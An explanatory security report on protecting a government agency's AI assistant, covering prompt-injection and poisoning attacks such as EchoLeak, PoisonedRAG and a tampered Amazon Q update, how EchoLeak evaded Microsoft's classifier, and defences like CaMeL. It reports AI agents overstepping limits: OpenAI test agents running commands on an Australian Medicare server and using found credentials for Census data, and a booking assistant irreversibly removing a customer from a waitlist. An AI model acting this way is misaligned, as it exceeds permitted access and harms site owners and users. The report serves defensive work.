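Limits on outgoing traffic work well because a model is large and its replies are small. A hypothetical model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. If the agency's server sends 10,000 replies of two kilobytes each day, its normal output is 20 megabytes a day. With a daily limit of 100 megabytes, a thief would need 1,400 days to get the weights out, or 350 days if he compressed them to half a byte each and lost some quality. The limit has to cover every way out, including backups, logs and administrators' connections. A big developer's limit is looser because its servers send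 out far more text.

Many operators could not set such a limit today because they don't know what their normal traffic looks like. Jay Gazlay, who manages CISA's vulnerability work, said in October 2026 that anyone running a mission-critical system should by now know what data leaves it, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*.

### FedRAMP's deadlines for fixing flaws

Cloud providers in FedRAMP have mostly scanned for vulnerabilities once a month. FedRAMP (2026) called that process insufficient in a notice of 16 June. New rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026. A provider that isn't ready by then can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, and agencies will be told about the plan. If the provider still isn't ready after that, FedRAMP will revoke its certification. FedRAMP had planned to require the rules in June 2027, with a grace period to January 2028,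 but moved the date up after CISA issued its directive.

The directive rests partly on CISA's concern that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and an attack. Attackers can compare the old code with the patched code to find the flaw that was fixed, and AI makes that comparison faster. FedRAMP's notice doesn't mention AI, but its rules require providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence otherwise. After the Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said that companies must adapt to AI-driven attacks.

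FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires the provider to judge whether someone could probably exploit each flaw, whether data from the internet could reach it, and how badly exploitation would hurt agencies, on a scale from N1 to N5. N5 means a debilitating effect on more than one agency. N4 means a debilitating effect on one agency or a disruptive effect on several.

The deadline then depends on the service's class, since FedRAMP now uses classes A to D instead of low, moderate and high. Class C covers common enterprise services that agencies may use in important government work, according to Bennet (2026), in *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*, so the benefits agency's model service would probably belong there. Class D is the strictest. These are the times that FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets for flaws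 that an attacker could probably exploit:

| Impact rating | Class C, reachable from the internet | Class C, not reachable | Class D, reachable from the internet | Class D, not reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2 days | 4 days | 12 hours | 1 day |
| N4 | 4 days | 8 days | 2 days | 8 days |
| N3 | 16 days | 32 days | 8 days | 16 days |
| N2 | 48 days | 128 days | 24 days | 96 days |

The time limit for dealing with a flaw starts when the provider finishes evaluating it. A Class C provider should check samples of its machines every three days, and has five days to evaluate a flaw after detecting it. A serious flaw that appears just after a check could therefore stay open for ten days without the provider missing any target (three until the next check, five for evaluation and two to deal with it). In Class D the equivalent total is three and a half days.

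Providers can also meet a deadline without patching if they lower the flaw's impact rating, for example by blocking the route to the faulty program. The deadlines are recommendations ("should"), while the process of finding and handling flaws is compulsory ("must"). The pressure on providers comes mainly from disclosure, because they must report to agencies at least monthly and explain any overdue flaw. If a flaw is still open after 192 days, they must list it as accepted and give their reasons.

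Some companies object that they lack the resources to fix flaws within days. SC Media reports that Waterman thinks such companies shouldn't sell to federal agencies. He has a good case for the worst flaws, since the rules allow months to fix minor ones. Doubleday reports in *FedRAMP pushes new cyber vulnerability rules to keep pace with AI* that by November providers were "scrambling" to adopt the rules.

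Sorting flaws correctly is probably harder than fixing the worst ones quickly. Gazlay said that most vulnerabilities can safely be ignored, and that he needs proof before he tells anyone to act. But he also said his team had used a frontier AI model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only interrupt a service, into one that let an attacker run code remotely. A provider that rated such a flaw N2 would allow itself months to fix a problem that should be fixed within days.

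The Container Toolkit flaw shows a different problem with the ratings, which depend partly on internet exposure. Wiz advised operators to ignore exposure when deciding which machines to patch first, because the attack arrives inside a container that someone has chosen to run. CISA's directive prioritizes flaws by four criteria: public exposure, known exploitation, ease of automation and technical impact. By CISA's July 2025 assessment, this flaw met only the technical impact criterion on a machine that was not publicly exposed. Under FedRAMP's rules it would probably be N5, since agencies share the hardware, and a Class C provider would have four days. A provider that runs containers uploaded by strangers could also count the flaw as reachable from the internet, which would leave two days. Neither set of rules covers the 59 days between Wiz's report to NVIDIA and NVIDIA's bulletin, when operators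 had no patch to install.

It is also unclear whether the rules cover prompt injection, which they don't mention. FedRAMP counts a flaw as reachable if data from the internet can trigger it, even deep inside a system, and gives SQL injection as an example. The benefits assistant's weakness to hostile emails fits that description, but the remedy the rules suggest, filtering the incoming data, doesn't reliably stop prompt injection. If FedRAMP did count it, providers would probably list it as an accepted vulnerability, which would at least give agencies a written explanation each month.

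### Controls that fit the servers

FedRAMP links its rule on detecting flaws to a long list of controls in SP 800-53, including CA-8 on penetration testing. The two that deal most directly with finding and fixing flaws are RA-5 (vulnerability monitoring and scanning) and SI-2 (flaw remediation). Three others apply to the leaks and thefts described above. SC-4 requires the system to prevent one user's information from reaching another through shared resources, which for a model service means clearing GPU memory between customers and separating their caches. SC-7 (boundary protection) covers traffic in both directions, including the limit on outgoing data. SC-39 requires the system to isolate running programs from one another. NIST's baseline for a moderate-impact system includes RA-5, SI-2 and these three.

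These controls suit the servers better than the model because ordinary code has versions. A scanner can tell whether a machine runs version 1.17.7 of the toolkit or the fixed version, 1.17.8, and an attacker can't undo the fix by rewording an email. The controls still leave some decisions to the agency. A provider that separates customers only with containers could claim to satisfy SC-39, even though the Container Toolkit flaw would have broken that separation. An agency that wants virtual machines or a secure enclave has to require them in the contract.

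For a hosted model, the provider does nearly all of this work, and the agency can only ask for evidence that the provider has done it. The agency still has to patch its own cloud account, protect its API keys and restrict access to its logs, which may contain most of the claimants' letters.

### Flaws that nobody has reported

The number of reported flaws depends on how hard people look for them. Google found that vulnerability disclosures doubled between January and July 2026, according to IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*. Most of the rise probably came from AI tools that find old flaws faster, since software did not become twice as bad in six months. Attackers can use the same tools and have no reason to publish what they find.

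Researchers also look for flaws where the search is easiest and pays best. They can download Triton or Ollama and examine it on their own machines, and contests offer prizes for breaking well-known products (Wiz reported the toolkit flaw through one, Pwn2Own Berlin). They can't do the same with serving software that a large provider wrote for itself, and the provider can often fix a flaw there without publishing anything. The monthly reports to agencies should show officials some of those flaws, but the public won't see them. If the benefits agency is choosing between a popular serving program with ten published flaws and an obscure one with none, it should ask the makers of the obscure one who has tried to break it.

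## Reported attacks through documents, tools and APIs

An attacker who can't break into the benefits agency's servers can still write to the agency and include instructions for its AI assistant. If the assistant could only show text to a caseworker, a successful prompt injection would produce a strange draft. Because it can also open case files and send mail, the same injection against the same model could email a claimant's medical history to a stranger.

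### Three connections that add up to a leak

Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection, uses "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines private data, text an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. The benefits assistant has all three, because it reads case files, accepts email from anyone and sends replies.

Removing the assistant's access to case files, its outgoing mail or the untrusted text it reads would stop the leak. Without the case files, it could explain the rules on working hours but couldn't apply them to the woman who has moved house. Without outgoing mail, it could only draft messages, and caseworkers would have to spend time sending them. The untrusted text is the hardest to remove, because caseworkers would have to type every question themselves and the assistant would still read claimants' letters in the case files.

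Adding a small feature can restore an assistant's ability to send data out. If the agency starts with the draft-only version and later lets the assistant book appointments, the assistant can put data in the notes of a calendar invitation to an outside address, even though its mail settings haven't changed.

The trifecta describes what an attacker needs to steal data. Altering or destroying records takes only the untrusted text and a tool that can change records, so a draft-only assistant that can edit addresses is still at risk.

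### Attacks on commercial products

Researchers found the first two flaws in this table and reported them to the makers. The other three cases were real attacks.

| Case | Route in | Known loss | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | One email | None | Microsoft changed its own service |
| GeminiJack, in Google's Gemini Enterprise (2025) | A shared document or calendar entry | None | Google separated the product from Vertex AI Search |
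| Amazon Q extension for programmers (July 2025) | A tampered update | None, according to Amazon's cloud company, AWS | AWS issued a patch after two days |
| Drift, a sales chatbot (August 2025) | Stolen access tokens | Customer records from more than 700 organisations, by Google's estimate | Salesloft, Drift's owner, cancelled the tokens |
| An unofficial connector for the Postmark email service (September 2025) | An update from the connector's publisher | Copies of emails that AI agents sent through it | The publisher deleted it |

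**EchoLeak** is an attack on Copilot, which answers an employee's questions by searching the mail, files and chats she can open. The attacker sends her an email with hidden instructions, and the attack works even if she never opens it. When she later asks Copilot about something else, its search picks up the email as relevant and adds it to Copilot's input. The instructions make Copilot copy private material from that input into the web address of an image. Her software fetches the image automatically, and the request sends the data to the attacker.

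Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past several defences in a row, including Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts and its removal of outside links from replies. The research team Aim Labs found the flaw and told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers could do little in those four months, since Microsoft runs the service. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

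**GeminiJack** worked in much the same way, except that the instructions were in a company's own documents or calendar and took effect when an employee's search retrieved them. An outsider can often put text there by sharing a document or sending an invitation.

**Amazon Q** is an extension that helps programmers write code and manage cloud services. An outsider used a poorly restricted access token to add a prompt to the official update, instructing the extension's agent to delete files, shut down servers and remove cloud data. AWS said that a mistake in the outsider's code kept it from running, so customers escaped damage. Any agency or contractor whose programmers used the extension would have received the same update.

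Drift held long-lived tokens that let it read its customers' sales databases. Thieves used those tokens to read the databases and searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems. They never had to fool a model, so integrity checks on the model would have made no difference.

The Postmark connector used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools. The connector worked properly for many versions, until an update made it secretly copy each outgoing email to an address the publisher controlled. Agencies that check a connector only when they install it would have missed the change.

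Governments use some of these products. GSA's deal with Microsoft includes Copilot, and the Pentagon's GenAI.mil offers a version of Gemini. The government versions may or may not have had the same flaws.

### Poisoned document stores

The benefits assistant finds the relevant rules by similarity. Its software cuts the rulebook into passages and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It turns the incoming question into a vector as well and scores each passage d against the question q:

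similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The best few passages, perhaps five, go into the model's input.

An attacker's passage has to rank among those five for the targeted question and then mislead the model. Ranking highly is easy because the attacker can word the passage to match the question. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. If the question "How do I report a change of address?" has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and the official passage, written in legal language, has (0.6, 0.8), the official passage scores 0.96. A planted passage that opens by repeating the question scores close to 1 and ranks first.

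A large document store gives little protection, because a planted passage competes only with others on the same subject. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues added five poisoned texts per target question to stores holding millions of texts, and models gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The number of poisoned texts mattered more than their share of the total, as in the training experiments.

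Few people can edit the agency's rulebook, so an attacker would have to steal one of their accounts. The risk grows if the contractor adds old emails to the store so that the assistant can look up similar cases, because any claimant can then add text to the store by sending an email. Help Net Security, citing the Center for Internet Security's report *Prompt Injections: The Inherent Threat to Generative AI*, describes a demonstration called Morris II that used this route. An email assistant saved a malicious message in its retrieval database, then copied the malicious prompt and sensitive information into emails it wrote later, so the prompt could spread to the recipients' assistants.

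A planted passage affects every claimant whose question retrieves it until someone finds it, whereas a hostile email normally affects one reply. Deleting the original email may leave the copy in the store, and the center also warns that other applications may read the same store. The damage is easier to repair than a backdoor in the model's weights because staff can delete a passage without retraining the model.

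The agency should keep the rulebook and the letters in separate stores. It could require two members of staff to change the rulebook, which would add little work because the rules don't change every day. The assistant would search old letters only within the sender's own file. It should also record which passages it used for each reply, so that staff who find a false passage can trace the people who received bad advice.

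### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies divide the risks of AI agents into five categories.

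- **Privilege risks.** An agent has more access than its task needs. In the agencies' example, a procurement agent can use the finance system, email and contract files. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can then approve payments, and the logs look normal.
- **Design and configuration risks.** A system may check permissions once, at startup, and rely on the old answer afterwards. A compromised scheduling component could then keep using account functions that should need a new check each time.
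- **Behaviour risks.** An agent may pursue its goal in a way that nobody wanted. One told to keep a server running might switch off security updates because they require restarts.
- **Structural risks.** Errors spread between connected agents and tools. One agent invents a fact, and the next one treats it as true.
- **Accountability risks.** After a wrong payment, investigators can't tell which agent, tool or design choice caused it, because the logs are scattered and very long.

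The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to increase the agents' access and independence in stages. They also suggest asking whether a process needs an agent, since simplifying or abolishing the process may be safer. Until standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

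That August, an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo that, which shows why reversibility matters. No attacker was involved, and the assistant got the class its user had asked for.

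Read strictly, the advice rules out the benefits agency's assistant, because case files are sensitive and a wrong address can misdirect a payment. The agency could start with an assistant that answers questions about forms and opening hours, and later let it draft replies. The advice doesn't define "low-risk", so each organisation decides for itself, and one that has already promised savings has a reason to apply the term broadly.

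The guidance contains dozens of recommendations but doesn't rank them or estimate their cost. Some depend on other models, such as having a second agent check a task against policy, or requiring several agents to agree on an action of moderate importance. If three agents each miss 5% of attacks independently, all three miss only 0.0125%. But if they run the same model and read the same hostile email, the combined miss rate could be close to 5%. The agencies list attacks on consensus between agents as a risk. Ordinary code would be a better check wherever someone can write the rule down.

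### Laboratory agents on government websites

The most prominent government cases of 2026 involved AI agents that belonged to OpenAI, not to a government agency. OpenAI was testing the agents on research questions, and some of them looked for answers on government websites.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on documents an Australian minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent told to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to an email from OpenAI, it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal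 program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

Not everyone accepted that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the site's archived code directed visitors to an address on the server that required no login, so the agent may have just followed the site's directions. OpenAI's email, which became public later, describes the page carrying out the agent's instructions, which a statistics page shouldn't do. Both accounts may be right, since the page could have been open to everyone and also have had a flaw that the agent used.

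Nobody in the Australian government noticed the incident for 83 days. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August but didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later.

The American cases were less serious. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*, citing the Washington Post, reports that an agent found login credentials exposed online and used them to access Census Bureau data, which OpenAI said was neither classified nor sensitive. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that other agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and shared it on an online forum. OpenAI said none of the American incidents amounted to a breach.

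Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, also found a crude hacking attempt on a website for the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that the attempt failed, the department found no effect on its systems, and OpenAI was still investigating. Transluce found other suspicious activity on federal and state websites, but could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI.

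These cases are weak evidence about attacks on government AI, because no agency's AI system took part and nobody is known to have planted instructions for the agents. The cases also can't give a rate of misbehaviour. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs and had led it to notify dozens of organisations by late September. Comparing those figures could understate the rate, because the review still had months to go and many of the runs may never have touched the internet.

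The evidence about ordinary government websites is stronger. An old flaw or a leaked password is now exposed to automated visitors that keep trying things, even when their operators mean no harm. The Census case should also concern agencies that plan to use agents for research. An agency's own agent might use a password it found on the web to log in to somebody else's system, and the agency would then have to explain the intrusion. *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites former officials who had already warned in August that agencies' own use of AI could open paths into government networks.

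### How well the defences work

Least privilege means giving the assistant only the access each task needs. For each email, ordinary code could issue a token that opens only the sender's file and expires after ten minutes. The agency would have to pay to build this into the case-records system. The method suits a narrow assistant better than a general one like Copilot, whose designers can't know in advance which files a question will need.

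Suppose the assistant proposes 300 address changes a day and a caseworker has to approve each one. If she takes two minutes to compare each change with the original email, approval takes ten hours of staff time. If she clicks after ten seconds, it takes 50 minutes, but she is probably no longer checking. The agency should therefore require approval only for changes that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse. Ordinary code should build the approval screen from the old record, the proposed change and the original email, because a summary from the model could repeat the attacker's claims.

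The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, with credentials that expire when the job is done. If the assistant used a caseworker's account, the logs wouldn't show which actions were hers and which were the assistant's. Short-lived tokens would also have reduced the damage in the Drift case, since a token that expires in an hour is of little use the next day. But separate identities don't stop prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still uses its own valid credentials.

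Size limits on outbound data help protect model weights because the files are huge, but a claimant's secret address is short enough to get through. To protect data like that, the filter has to restrict destinations. Allow lists, which name the permitted destinations, work only if outsiders can't collect data at any of them. Help Net Security describes a demonstration in which hidden instructions on a documentation page made a coding assistant, Antigravity, send code and cloud keys to an outside service that its default settings allowed.

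Code can remove links and images from the benefits assistant's replies and send the replies only to the address on the claimant's file. But the assistant can also change that address, so an attacker might first ask for a change of address and then for a copy of the latest decision letter, both of which would be permitted actions. The agency can prevent this by confirming each change through the old address and holding back sensitive letters for a few days, though this causes some delay for people who really have moved.

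*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses two models to keep untrusted text away from decisions. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second reads the untrusted documents and can return values, such as a date or an address, but can't use tools. Ordinary code runs the plan, tracks where every value came from and checks it against a policy before each action. On AgentDojo, the test suite that CAISI used, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. A guarantee that clever wording can't undo seems worth the drop of seven percentage points, though the guarantee is only as good as the policy.

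CaMeL assumes that the user can be trusted and the documents can't. That works when a caseworker asks for a summary of the morning's mail. In the benefits agency's main task, however, requests come from outside the agency, so there is no trusted request to plan from. The agency could write the plans itself. The model would sort each email into one of a few types, such as "change of address" or "question about a payment", and copy any new address into a form. Code would do the rest. An injected instruction could still make the model choose the wrong type or copy the wrong address, but it couldn't add a new action. Unusual emails would go to a caseworker, and the agency would have to count them before it could estimate the savings.

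### Controls for the connections

Five controls from SP 800-53 apply most directly.

| Control | What it requires | For the benefits assistant | In NIST's starting set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-4, information flow enforcement | The system enforces rules on where information may go | Replies go only to confirmed addresses, without links or images | Moderate and high |
| AC-6, least privilege | Users and programs get only the access they need | One claimant's file for each email | Moderate and high |
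| IA-9, service identification and authentication | Programs prove their identity before they exchange data | The case-records system accepts only the assistant's own keys | None |
| SA-9, external system services | Outside providers meet the agency's security requirements, and the agency checks | Contracts for the model and every connector require notice of incidents and changes | Low, moderate and high |
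| CA-3, information exchange | Officials approve and document exchanges between systems | An approved agreement for each link to another organisation | Low, moderate and high |

NIST leaves IA-9 out of all three of its security control baselines, so the agency would have to add it itself. That would be worthwhile because AI agents constantly exchange data with other programs.

AC-4 is harder to apply than the table suggests. A firewall can check a document's label, but a model mixes all its input together and its output has no labels. The safe rule is to treat each output as being as sensitive as the most sensitive thing the model read:

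output sensitivity = max(sensitivity of every input)

Under this rule, a reply about opening hours becomes confidential if the case file was in the model's input. The agency can avoid this by giving the model the file only when the question requires it.

CA-3 also assumes that connections are few and change slowly, but an employee may be able to add an MCP connector in a minute. The Five Eyes agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions. Such a list would have protected an agency from the bad update to the Postmark connector if the agency had approved only an earlier version and blocked automatic updates. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised organisations to have ways to interrupt or halt an agent. For a connector, that means being able to cancel its tokens at once.

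### Attacks missing from the reports

Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, but it could judge only from the evidence it had. A successful attack would have left an email, an employee's question and a request for an image, which could easily pass as normal traffic. Services Australia learned about the intrusion on its portal only because the company responsible wrote to the agency, which a criminal would not have done.

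As with server flaws, the published cases are skewed towards products that researchers can get hold of, so a flaw in the benefits agency's own assistant would probably never receive a CVE number. Many of the reports also come from companies that sell AI security, which have a commercial reason to stress the danger. Their findings can still be correct, and Microsoft did fix the flaw that Aim Labs reported.

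An agency can improve its chances of noticing a theft by planting a false record, often called a canary. It invents a claimant with a distinctive name and reference number and sets its mail filter to raise an alarm if either appears in an outgoing message, since no legitimate reply should contain them. The alarm would catch a thief who copies many files at once, but not one who takes only a single person's address.

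## Audits, surveys and cases of human access

The alarm would also go off if a caseworker emailed the planted claimant's file to a friend. People with accounts don't have to trick the model, because the agency has already given them access. Four groups have access to the benefits assistant, and each could do a different kind of harm.

| Group | What they can read | What they can change | How they might leak it |
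|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Their own prompts, the replies, and any file their accounts can open | Drafts, ratings of drafts, approvals | Pasting a case file into an outside chatbot |
| The agency's administrators | Everyone's prompts in the logs, and the system instructions | The instructions, permissions and document store, and often the logs | Losing a password that opens all of this |
| The contractor's engineers | The fine-tuning examples, the connecting code and its keys | The examples and the code | Keeping old emails on a laptop, or publishing a key by mistake |
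| The vendor's staff | Prompts that the service stores, if the contract allows it | The model, its filters and the service itself | Opening a customer's data while fixing a fault |

System instructions are the fixed text that the agency's software puts before every request. They are less private than claimants' letters, but they usually list the assistant's tools and limits, which helps anyone planning a prompt injection. Administrators are the most dangerous group inside the agency because they can read everyone's prompts and may be able to delete the record of what they did. The agency can prevent that deletion by copying its logs to a store that administrators can't edit.

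### Unapproved chatbots

"Shadow AI" is the use of AI tools without the IT department's approval. The best-known case, however, involves an official who had limited approval. In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were sensitive but not classified. According to TRT World's summary of the story, he had asked for special permission soon after he arrived in May, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent, blocked ChatGPT for most staff. CISA's monitoring raised several alerts in August. Senior DHS officials then reviewed the damage, but the press did not learn what they concluded.

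CISA replied that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was short and limited, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception*. Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT* repeats an unnamed DHS official's claim to Politico that Gottumukkala had forced the agency to give him the tool and then abused it. CISA also said that he last used ChatGPT in mid-July. This is compatible with the officials' timeline, because staff may have received or examined alerts in August about uploads from July, but IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* treats it as disproof.

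CDO Magazine's *Homeland Security Restricts Employees from Using Commercial AI Systems* (2025) reports that the DHS chief information officer had told the department's technology offices to restrict commercial tools and had directed staff to internal ones. DHS had launched its own chatbot, DHSChat, earlier that year, so staff did have an alternative. The block worked for people without an exception. Monitoring detected uploads by the man who had one, but an alert about an upload comes too late to get the document back. Senior officials are also a bad group to exempt, since they handle more sensitive papers than most.

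Agencies can look for unapproved AI use in their network traffic. *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, recommended that the Internal Revenue Service use its traffic logs to identify visits to outside AI sites and block those sites. This method catches a caseworker who opens a free chatbot at her desk, but not one who photographs a letter and uploads it from her own phone.

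### Inventories and what they leave out

Federal law requires agencies to list their uses of AI, which officials call use cases. Auditors have mostly examined these lists, because an agency can't control access to a tool it doesn't know about.

The inspector general of the Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviewed all 82 AI uses the department reported as operational in its 2024 inventory. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) found that 73 of them went into operation without an authorization to operate, and that two of the other nine lacked required paperwork. The inspectors also picked eight uses that looked likely to affect people's rights, safety or access to services, and found that the department had not done or documented the required review of any of them. They blamed a process that put adoption ahead of security.

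A missing ATO means that no senior official has accepted the risk on the record. It doesn't show how easily someone could break into the system, and the inspectors reported no breach. The expert panel in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a May report on the Small Business Administration, called the government's authorisation process cumbersome. That is one likely reason for the gap, as staff who want a tool quickly may find it easier not to seek authorisation.

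USDA agreed with all four recommendations. It promised a checklist by the end of June to identify AI in IT purchases, and a process by the end of December to review the risk when AI enters an authorised system. The checklist should improve the inventory, which had depended on an annual request for staff to report their own uses. It won't cover free tools, such as chatbots used in a browser, because staff don't purchase them.

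The IRS's inventory is longer and has similar problems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reviewed the 126 active uses in the agency's June 2025 inventory and found at least one fault in 62 entries. Over a quarter did not state a benefit. The inventory also omitted several tools that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases, and GAO had earlier found that it left out the AI that ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials said they hadn't known that ID.me used AI. Work began in November 2022 on a tool that looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS systems, but the tool did not appear in the inventory until June 2025.

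Late entries make growth in AI use look faster than it was. The IRS list went from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126, nearly thirteen times as many. But the IRS started only 84 of the 126 between June 2022 and June 2025, so about 42 were already under way, and real growth was closer to threefold, ignoring uses that ended in the meantime. Late entries may also inflate the growth in GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), in which 11 agencies reported 571 AI uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI uses went from 32 to 282, probably too large a jump for late reporting to explain.

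The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, but it has fewer people to carry them out. Its research unit alone lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, and the team that checked the inventory suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts.

The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024 and then listed seven uses in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Officials told GAO that all seven were still in early development. The DHS inspector general asked DHS components to use the department's common process for identifying, assessing and tracking AI, and DHS agreed with the findings (Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025)).

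In a survey by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, 82% of respondents reported daily use of generative AI in their state or territorial governments, a figure that Help Net Security cites. The 51 respondents are nearly all the state and territorial chief information officers, so sampling error hardly matters. But the figure doesn't measure how many employees use these tools, so a state where a dozen people try a chatbot counts the same as one where 50,000 use it. Chief information officers also know most about the tools they bought, so the survey provides little information about tools that staff found for themselves.

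### One user with unusual access

In *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), GAO tested the controls on one person at the Treasury. The report covers payment software rather than AI, but an AI assistant connected to the same databases would need the same controls on its users.

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 and ordered agencies to give its staff prompt access to their unclassified systems. Two members of Treasury's DOGE team worked on systems at the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which makes most federal payments. One of them, employee A, had no account and asked bureau staff to show the data on their own screens. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) couldn't establish which systems A saw, because the logs recorded only the people who were typing. An AI assistant makes it easier to see data without being logged. If a caseworker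 asks a colleague with wider permissions to put a question to the assistant, the log will show only the colleague.

Employee B could view, copy and print data in three systems. For about a day, B could also alter data in one of them, because an administrator misread a request that had changed several times before approval. GAO found no sign that B used this access to alter data. B received a laptop without signing the bureau's security rules, and officials later treated the fact that B had the laptop as proof that B had signed them. B also left before completing the required training.

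On 30 January, B sent two DOGE staff at another agency an unencrypted file with the names of more than 350 people and the payments they had received. The bureau's data loss prevention tool, which scans outgoing messages for sensitive content, missed the file. Officials had set up the tool mainly to detect personal data leaving the federal government. They found the email only when they examined the laptop after B resigned.

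GAO checked the bureau against 14 controls from SP 800-53 and found five fully in place. It made six recommendations. The bureau agreed with three, including verifying that the access granted matches the access approved, and took no clear position on the others. It argued that some of its procedures did not apply to B, who worked for the Treasury, not the bureau. Treasury officials rated the emailed file as low risk because it held no Social Security numbers or addresses. According to a letter to the Treasury published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the department's inspector general later audited the payment systems' controls and called them "generally adequate" but found weaknesses.

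GAO did not name employee B, but Government Executive (2026) reports that the details match Marko Elez, who later worked for DOGE at other agencies. In July 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that Elez had posted a script containing a private key on a public code site. The key gave access to dozens of language models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, and reportedly still worked after the script was taken down. Deleting a script doesn't cancel its key, so the owner also has to revoke the key. The benefits agency's contractor could make the same mistake with a key to the case records, which would do much more harm. Scanning code for keys before it leaves the contractor's network would prevent most such mistakes, and keys that expire within hours would limit the harm from the rest.

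### The vendor's engineers

Agencies set rules for vendors' staff in contracts but can rarely see whether the staff follow them. In July 2025 the newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the Pentagon. The engineers described what needed doing, and Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts", entered the commands for them. ProPublica found that many escorts lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful.

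Microsoft at first defended the arrangement, saying that its staff abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems and that it followed the government's requirements. Within days it said engineers in China would no longer give technical help on the Pentagon's cloud. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review and said foreign engineers should never have access to the department's systems. The story described a risk but did not report any known theft.

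The arrangement technically met the personnel rules, since everyone who worked directly on the system had a clearance. Screening can show that an escort is trustworthy, but the escort also needs to understand the commands. An agency that buys a model service should therefore ask which employees of the vendor and its subcontractors can reach its prompts, where they are, who supervises them and whether the supervisors could do the same job.

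### Whether a vendor can change or disable a model

Vendors can also affect a system without reading anything in it. This became a legal question in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over terms of use. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

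In court filings that March, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour before or during military operations if it thought someone was crossing its limits. Anthropic replied in sworn statements that it could not do this. The military ran Claude on systems that the company's staff couldn't reach, the model had no remote off switch, and any update needed approval from the government and its cloud provider.

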